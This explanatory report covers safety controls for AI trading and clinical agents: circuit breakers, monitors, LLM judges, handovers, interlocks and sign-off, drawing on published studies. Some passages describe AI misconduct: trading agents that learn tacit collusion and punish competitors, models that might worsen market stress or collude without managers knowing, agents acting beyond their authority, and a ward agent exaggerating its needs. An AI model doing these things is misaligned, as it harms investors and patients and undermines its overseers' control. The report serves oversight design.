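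US thresholds are further apart. In March 2020 the market reached the 7% threshold on four days and never reached 13%, though it closed down 12% on one of those days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But the group's members run or trade on the system they were judging, and nobody can observe how the market would have behaved on those days without halts.

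The simulations don't show whether agents would sell early to get ahead of a halt, because the information given to the models didn't mention one. Halting only the agents may create less pressure to sell early than halting the whole market, since everyone else can still trade. The simulations do address a different concern, that a halt keeps investors from selling after genuine bad news. When the stock's true value fell by 8%, uncontrolled agents pushed the price about 10% below its new value, and their owners did worse than if they had held the stock.

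### Collusion between trading agents

Agents that sell at the same time because they read the same news aren't colluding, since they usually lose money by selling together. Trading agents can also learn to hold back from competing, as pricing agents in shops can.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated traders that had private information about a share's value and learned by trial and error. Without communicating, the traders learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which kept their profits high and made prices less informative. In some markets, they learned to punish any trader that traded too much. In others, a few bad results made all of them avoid aggressive trading.

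These programs weren't language models, so the result may not carry over directly to language models. It still suggests a gap in the controls, because trading too cautiously doesn't exceed a position limit, trigger a price band or cause a crash. To detect it, an exchange would have to compare profits and trading patterns across firms over long periods.

### What regulators have said about AI agents

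In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that similar models could cause herding, with firms taking the same positions. It also considered the possibility that models might learn to profit from market stress and act to make it more likely, or might collude without their managers' knowledge. Wang and Saxena report that the Bank warned publicly in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown.

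In December 2025, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, published a report on AI. Ross and colleagues cite it for the concern that firms using similar models will behave more alike and become harder to supervise. The same month, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warned that agents might act without human approval or beyond their intended authority, and suggested that firms consider limiting what agents can do.

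In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about AI trading agents, including whether the agents might herd. Robinhood, a retail broker, reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026.

Rule 15c3-5 already covers these agents' orders, because it applies to everything a broker sends to the market. But its capital limits apply to each customer and to the broker, so thousands of customers can each stay within their limits while their agents all sell the same stock. A broker that hosts many agents can see their combined orders before they reach an exchange and could freeze them through a single fast path. If the agents are spread across many brokers, only the exchanges or a regulator could add up their orders.

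## Controls for clinical support agents

Clinical agents need many of the same limits as trading agents, as well as controls that detect when a necessary action hasn't been taken. Freezing every agent for ten minutes can steady a falling market, but in a hospital it could leave a patient without an urgent drug or test.

### Advice to clinicians, advice to patients and direct action

A clinical agent can advise a clinician, advise a patient, or act directly, for example by changing a drug order in the patient's electronic record. The same mistake has different consequences in each case, because different people have a chance to catch it:

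| Mistake | Advice to a clinician | Advice to a patient | Direct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | A summary shows someone else's kidney results, and the clinician may notice | The patient follows advice meant for someone else | One patient gets a drug they don't need, and another misses one they do |
| Old medication list | The agent suggests a drug that interacts with one started yesterday, and a pharmacist can still object | The patient resumes a blood thinner that the surgeon had stopped | The agent renews the blood thinner, and the pharmacy supplies it |
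| Missed escalation | A summary leaves out a falling blood pressure, but nurses may find it on their rounds | The patient stays at home with a dangerous symptom, and no clinician knows | The agent marks the case as resolved, which removes it from the nurses' queue |

Ordinary code can prevent many errors that involve the wrong patient or an outdated medication list. Before an order takes effect, the record system can require two matching identifiers, such as a name and a date of birth. It can also reread the list and reject doses outside the normal range.

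These checks run when an agent attempts something, so they can't catch an agent that fails to alert anyone. Catching that failure requires a check triggered by an event or a timer. For example, when a patient reports chest pain, code can create an urgent task for a nurse whatever the agent concludes, and alert a second person if nobody opens the task within a few minutes. Such checks matter most for agents that advise patients, because no professional reads the advice before the patient acts on it.

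### A postoperative case, step by step

Mirto and colleagues constructed a case in which a patient recovering from surgery reports a new symptom to an agent. They combined failures described in other research with invented details, so the case shows how monitors could work together but not how often such failures happen.

| Step | What happens | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The patient reports the symptom, and the agent opens a session | Nothing |
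| 2 | The agent retrieves kidney results that are 105 minutes old, although the limit for medication decisions is 60 | A freshness check blocks the process until new results arrive |
| 3 | The agent classifies the symptom as routine discomfort, but a reworded version of the message gets a different classification | A consistency check flags the difference |
| 4 | The agent drafts advice about changing a medication and doesn't alert staff | An escalation rule alerts them |
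| 5 | The agent records the case as resolved, without linking its advice to the results it used | An audit flags the missing link |
| 6 | A follow-up task enters the nurses' queue at low priority and misses the shift handover | A timer on handoffs alerts staff |

Each component could pass its own tests. The record system returns a valid record, the classifier meets its accuracy target, and the message is well written. A working freshness check stops the process at step 2. The later rows describe what would happen if nobody enforced that block.

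The block at step 2 has to be narrow. Old kidney results are a good reason to hold back advice about doses, because the kidneys clear many drugs from the body, but not to delay telling a nurse. If the block froze the whole session, the patient would wait for a blood test while no clinician knew about the symptom. Mirto and colleagues point out that even with new results, the agent would still have failed to alert staff at step 4.

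A safer version would alert a nurse at step 1 if the symptom is on a list of possible danger signs. At step 3 it would use the more urgent of the two classifications, and at step 5 only a nurse could close the case. This would give nurses more work, so the hospital would have to choose the symptoms on the list carefully.

The 60-minute limit is only an example. Each type of data needs its own limit, because a recent result can be wrong and some old information, such as a date of birth, stays valid.

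### Most severe errors are omissions

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2026) measured how often medical advice from AI systems could cause harm. It used 100 cases built from questions that Stanford doctors had sent electronically to specialists in ten fields. Each case also had ten variants, with changes to details that shouldn't affect the right answer.

Each case had a list of actions a doctor might take, 4,249 across all cases, and three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7, 8 or 9 means that leaving the action out could cause mild, moderate or severe harm, respectively. A rating of 3, 2 or 1 means that recommending it could cause mild, moderate or severe harm, and ratings from 4 to 6 mean the action is uncertain. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way.

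The main comparison covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. Recommending nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any model's.

These figures describe what could happen if someone treated the answer as a complete plan, so they aren't injury rates. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide anyway. Comparing a model with doing nothing also favours the model, because the usual alternative is a doctor's own judgment. But it is the right comparison for designing a halt, because a stopped agent recommends nothing.

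### What should happen when a clinical agent stops

An agent that stops without alerting anyone can be worse than no agent, because staff may assume it is still working. If the software in the postoperative case crashed after step 1, the patient would expect a reply and the nurses wouldn't know there was a question. A clinical agent is in a safe state when a named clinician knows about the case, has the information they need, and has accepted responsibility for it.

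Hospital staff often hand over patients in a fixed format, such as SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation). A handover from an agent should cover the same ground and also describe the agent's own work:

| Field | Example from the postoperative case |
|---|---|
| Patient | Name and date of birth |
| Urgency | New symptom after surgery, reported at 14:05, needs a response by 14:20 |
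| Original message | The patient's own words |
| Evidence and its age | Kidney results from 12:20, medication list updated at 09:00 |
| Actions taken | None; a draft about medication exists, but the patient hasn't received it |
| Doubts | Two wordings of the message led to different classifications |
| Responsible person | Duty nurse, then the on-call doctor if the nurse doesn't accept within five minutes |

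The clinician needs the patient's own words because the agent's classification may be wrong. A list of the agent's actions keeps the clinician from repeating an order or wrongly assuming the agent has placed one.

Ordinary code should send the handover, since the agent may be what failed. The code therefore has to save the handover details while the agent works, and it should keep sending alerts until someone accepts the case. If a nurse and a doctor each miss 5% of alerts independently, both miss only one in 400. But an emergency on the ward could occupy both of them, so a backup on another ward would be safer. The patient should also get an automatic message with a phone number to call.

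A network failure could stop every agent at once and send hundreds of handovers to the same staff. The hospital needs a way to sort these handovers by urgency and enough staff to take over the most urgent ones, which limits how much work it can safely give to agents.

### The infusion-pump interlock

Some hospital patients control their own pain relief by pressing a button on a pump that delivers an opioid. Too much of the drug can stop them breathing. The pump limits the dose, but a normal dose can be too much for some patients, and a visitor may press the button while the patient sleeps.

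Engineers designed an interlock for this problem well before language-model agents existed. A separate monitor measures the patient's breathing or blood oxygen, and a small program stops the pump if the readings become dangerous.

The interlock is safer if the pump needs permission to keep running. For example, the program could grant permission for 30 seconds at a time. The permission expires and the pump stops if the readings become dangerous, the program crashes or a cable comes loose. The opioid already in the patient's body keeps acting, so the program has to stop the pump early. It also has to call a nurse, because stopping the pump doesn't restore the patient's breathing.

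This design works because the danger has a measurable sign and stopping the drug is fairly safe. The patient may be in pain until a nurse arrives, but pain is less dangerous than an overdose. Stopping a drug that keeps up blood pressure could be fatal within minutes, so a better fallback there is to continue at the last safe rate and call for help.

A patient who receives extra oxygen can have normal blood oxygen while their breathing slows, so an oxygen sensor alone may react too late. If the sensor often slips off and stops the pump needlessly, staff may disconnect the interlock.

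A similar interlock could limit an agent that adjusts the dose of a drug with quick, measurable effects. It couldn't protect against a wrong diagnosis, because no sensor can detect one in time.

### Whether models catch unsafe clinical actions

A second language model can check actions that are too complicated for a sensor or a simple rule. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested how well this works using 193 correct runs in a simulated record system and 416 copies of them with one error each. Six open models judged the correct and faulty runs separately.

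What the judges could see made a large difference. The middle columns of this table show how many percentage points more often they flagged the faulty runs than the correct ones:

| What the judges saw | Errors that didn't change the final answer | Errors that changed it | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −1 | 0 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 46 | 16 | 39% |
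| Also the record system's replies | 81 | 68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 81 | 59 | 6% |

When the judges saw only the final answer, they flagged half of all runs but couldn't tell good runs from bad ones. Access to the patient's record fixed most of this problem. Seeing the agent's reasoning didn't help them overall and made them worse at detecting false values, perhaps because it made those values seem plausible. A clinical monitor should therefore get its evidence from the record system.

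Ghafouri also compared the judges with a rule-based program that checked each run against the full record:

| Error | Caught by the rules | Caught by most judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 100% | 85% |
| Laboratory check skipped | 100% | 95% |
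| Order reported but never placed | 100% | 90% |
| False value reported | 70% | 35% |
| All errors | 71% | 87% |

Together they caught 97%, because each caught errors that the other missed. False values remained the hardest to catch. In nine of 40 reviewed cases in which a judge called a run safe, the explanation stated that the value contradicted the record.

MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with medical training, was a worse judge than the general version. It missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine.

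If 1% of runs contained an error, three-quarters of even the best judge's warnings would be false alarms. The study can't show the rules' false-alarm rate, because the rules helped to select the correct runs. It also used short tasks with one planted error each, and didn't test any of the leading commercial models, which may be better judges.

### Whether panels of medical models are safer

Another approach is to have several models work on the answer itself. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) tested three panels of four models on 100 written eye cases. The models answered separately and ranked each other's anonymous answers, and then one wrote a final answer.

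| Type of model | Correct diagnosis, single models | Correct diagnosis, panel | Harmful answers, single models | Harmful answers, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading commercial | 90.8% | 95.0% | 22.5% | 10.0% |
| Fast commercial | 86.5% | 96.0% | 31.8% | 16.0% |
| Open | 83.2% | 91.0% | 38.5% | 22.0% |

The panels roughly halved the harm, but the table compares them with the average of their members. Comparing them with the best member working alone would be a harder test. A language model graded the answers. The best panel gave ten harmful answers but only five wrong diagnoses, so at least half of its harmful answers came with the right diagnosis.

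Wu and colleagues tested similar arrangements on their own cases. Adding reviewers didn't always help, and a badly chosen combination could make answers worse. The gains depended on a strong model as the final reviewer. Answers reviewed by another company's model scored 2.6 points higher on their combined score than self-reviewed answers, but the quality of the final reviewer mattered more.

According to Ghafouri, *MedAgentAudit* (2025) identifies failures in how medical agents collaborate. Like other groups of agents, a medical panel can reach a false consensus.

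Intensive care is a harder test because the patient's condition keeps changing. *RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents records from 94 intensive-care stays. At each point in a stay, an agent saw only what staff could have known by then. Senior physicians who had read the full record of the stay judged which actions were needed and which were dangerous.

One version of the agent searched the record for relevant earlier periods. The other used a shared memory, in which separate agents stored summaries and hypotheses about the patient. The memory helped the agents find more of the needed actions, but they also recommended more dangerous ones:

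| Model | Needed actions found, search | Needed actions found, memory | Dangerous recommendations, search | Dangerous recommendations, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 53.4% | 23.4% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.3% | 53.4% | 21.6% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.4% | 35.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

Shen and colleagues found that the agents tended to recognise part of a condition and recommend the full treatment before ruling out reasons against it. They also conclude that agents stick to early interpretations. Part of their evidence is that Qwen found more of the needed actions (42.0%) without its stored hypotheses, although its dangerous recommendations also rose, to 14.1%.

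For Gemini, removing the hypotheses from the memory cut dangerous recommendations from 30.0% to 8.8%, but removing any other part had almost the same effect. Each version ran only once. This experiment doesn't establish that stored interpretations mislead agents, though the idea is plausible.

The physicians' hindsight also makes the agents look worse, since some dangers may have become clear only later. With the full record of the stay, Gemini agreed with the physicians almost perfectly. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents' weakness is in combining evidence over time, but part of the difference is that the full record also includes what happened next.

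The two kinds of study are compatible. An eye case presents all the evidence at once, so a second model can correct a mistake in reasoning. In intensive care, several models that read the same outdated summary are likely to make the same mistake. Every reviewer should therefore receive the current record, and stored hypotheses should expire unless new evidence supports them.

### Decisions that a clinician can check

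*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that makes decisions without writing text. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every option on a list, such as tests or diagnoses. Ordinary code then applies fixed rules, for example ordering a test if its probability reaches 0.5. The system saves every question, every probability and the information available at the time.

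The agent correctly diagnosed 86.5% of 546 past emergency admissions, compared with 86.1% to 91.7% for a conventional language-model agent running on three different models. It took about two seconds per case, while the conventional agent took more than 90. At that speed, a reviewer can remove one test result, rerun the case and see whether the diagnosis changes.

The agent's confidence was useful for choosing which cases to hand to a clinician. It was confident in 269 cases and correct in 265 of them. The other 277 cases contained 67 of its 71 errors, so a clinician reviewing those cases would find an error in about one in four.

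In each of the four confident errors, the agent followed a single imaging report. In one case, an ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis" (an inflamed gallbladder), but the recorded diagnosis was pancreatitis. Removing the report corrected the diagnosis in the three other cases. A hospital could add a rule that sends a case to a clinician whenever one report causes most of the agent's confidence.

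The agent also checked its drug orders. In one case it chose an antibiotic for a patient with a listed allergy to a related drug. The check flagged that choice and the next one but passed the third.

A fixed list prevents the agent from inventing a test, but the agent also can't choose anything the designers left out. Bao and colleagues used only past records, so they don't know whether clinicians would make better decisions with the agent's help. Each hospital would have to check the confidence threshold on its own patients.

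### The limits of clinician sign-off

Hospitals can require a clinician to approve an agent's advice or orders before they take effect. Sign-off works better for visible mistakes, such as an unusually high dose, than for omissions, because an incomplete plan can look complete.

Wu and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 101 US physicians each wrote plans for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked. AI assistance improved the physicians' plans, but they still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. The physicians often left out GPT-5.4's good suggestions. Including all of its suggestions would have raised their plans' scores above GPT-5.4's.

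The physicians wrote plans rather than approving an agent's orders, so this is indirect evidence about sign-off. It still suggests that sign-off might improve if clinicians wrote down the most important actions before seeing the agent's plan, and if the software then prompted them about each difference between their list and the plan, including suggestions they dropped.

Clinicians and models can also make the same mistakes. Bao and colleagues asked three intensive-care clinicians to predict deaths in 72 cases, chosen to include many that their agent got wrong. In 20 of the 33 cases where the agent's 90-day prediction was wrong, at least two of the three clinicians were wrong too. The clinicians' approval would have added little protection in those 20 cases. Their errors don't imply carelessness, since some deaths are hard to predict.

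These clinicians took a median of 1.2 minutes to review a case after making their own prediction, which took 3.4 minutes. At that rate, reviewing 100 cases would take two hours, or almost eight if the clinician first formed an independent opinion. A hospital could ask for independent opinions only on high-risk orders.

Clinicians who sign off on an agent's output shouldn't be held responsible for problems they could not have detected. According to Bao and colleagues, the American Medical Association has proposed that developers, hospitals and clinicians share responsibility.

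### Rules for medical software

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from US regulation as a medical device, but only if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption covers only recommendations to professionals, so software that advises patients doesn't qualify. An agent that changes orders by itself probably doesn't qualify either.

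For AI software that counts as a medical device, the US Food and Drug Administration has final guidance on plans in which manufacturers can describe the changes they expect to make and how they will test them. The agency's guidance on managing these devices throughout their lifetime is still a draft. In the EU, the Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale and keep detailed documentation. Non-binding official guidance explains how these duties fit with the EU's AI Act.

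These rules matter for agents because a developer may replace the underlying model several times a year, and each replacement can change how the whole system behaves. Mirto and colleagues argue that regulators now expect evidence about a product's whole lifetime, while engineers still lack an agreed way to produce it. They cite a review of 49 healthcare agents, almost none of which had methods to detect and correct gradual changes in behaviour.

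### Allocating beds and staff

Quotas and priorities can divide computing credits fairly well, but a hospital bed raises an ethical question that no allocation method can settle. Suppose three patients need the last intensive-care bed:

| Patient | Chance of survival without the bed | Chance of survival with it | Rule that favours this patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | Treat the sickest first |
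| B | 50% | 90% | Save the most lives |
| C, who arrived first | 80% | 95% | First come, first served |

The bed helps B most, raising B's chance of survival by 40 percentage points. But A is the most likely to die without it, and C has waited longest. Software can apply any of these rules consistently and record the reason, but it can't determine which is right. The hospital should therefore choose the rule openly, with clinicians and the public, before any agent uses it. If nobody chooses, the agents will still favour some patients over others, and staff may not know why.

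Predictions of death are a risky basis for allocating beds. The agent built by Bao and colleagues ranked emergency patients by risk fairly well. In about 87% of comparisons between a patient who died within 30 days and one who survived, it gave the higher risk to the patient who died. But a high risk of death doesn't show how much a bed would help. Doctors also sometimes limit treatment early for patients they expect to die, and the records may reflect those decisions. An agent that relied on such predictions could deny beds to patients like those who received less care in the past.

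As with computing credits, a ward's agent could exaggerate the ward's needs, so the allocation program should take its figures from patient records, and a clinician should check any that need judgment. Only a clinician should decide to take a bed away from a patient, because moving the patient back later may not undo the harm.

An agent that assigns staff could move a nurse from a quiet ward to a busy one, leaving a single nurse on the quiet ward with 12 patients, one of whom then gets worse. Code can enforce a minimum number of nurses on every ward. A higher minimum protects the quiet ward but leaves fewer nurses to send to the busy one, so people have to decide how much risk each ward should bear.
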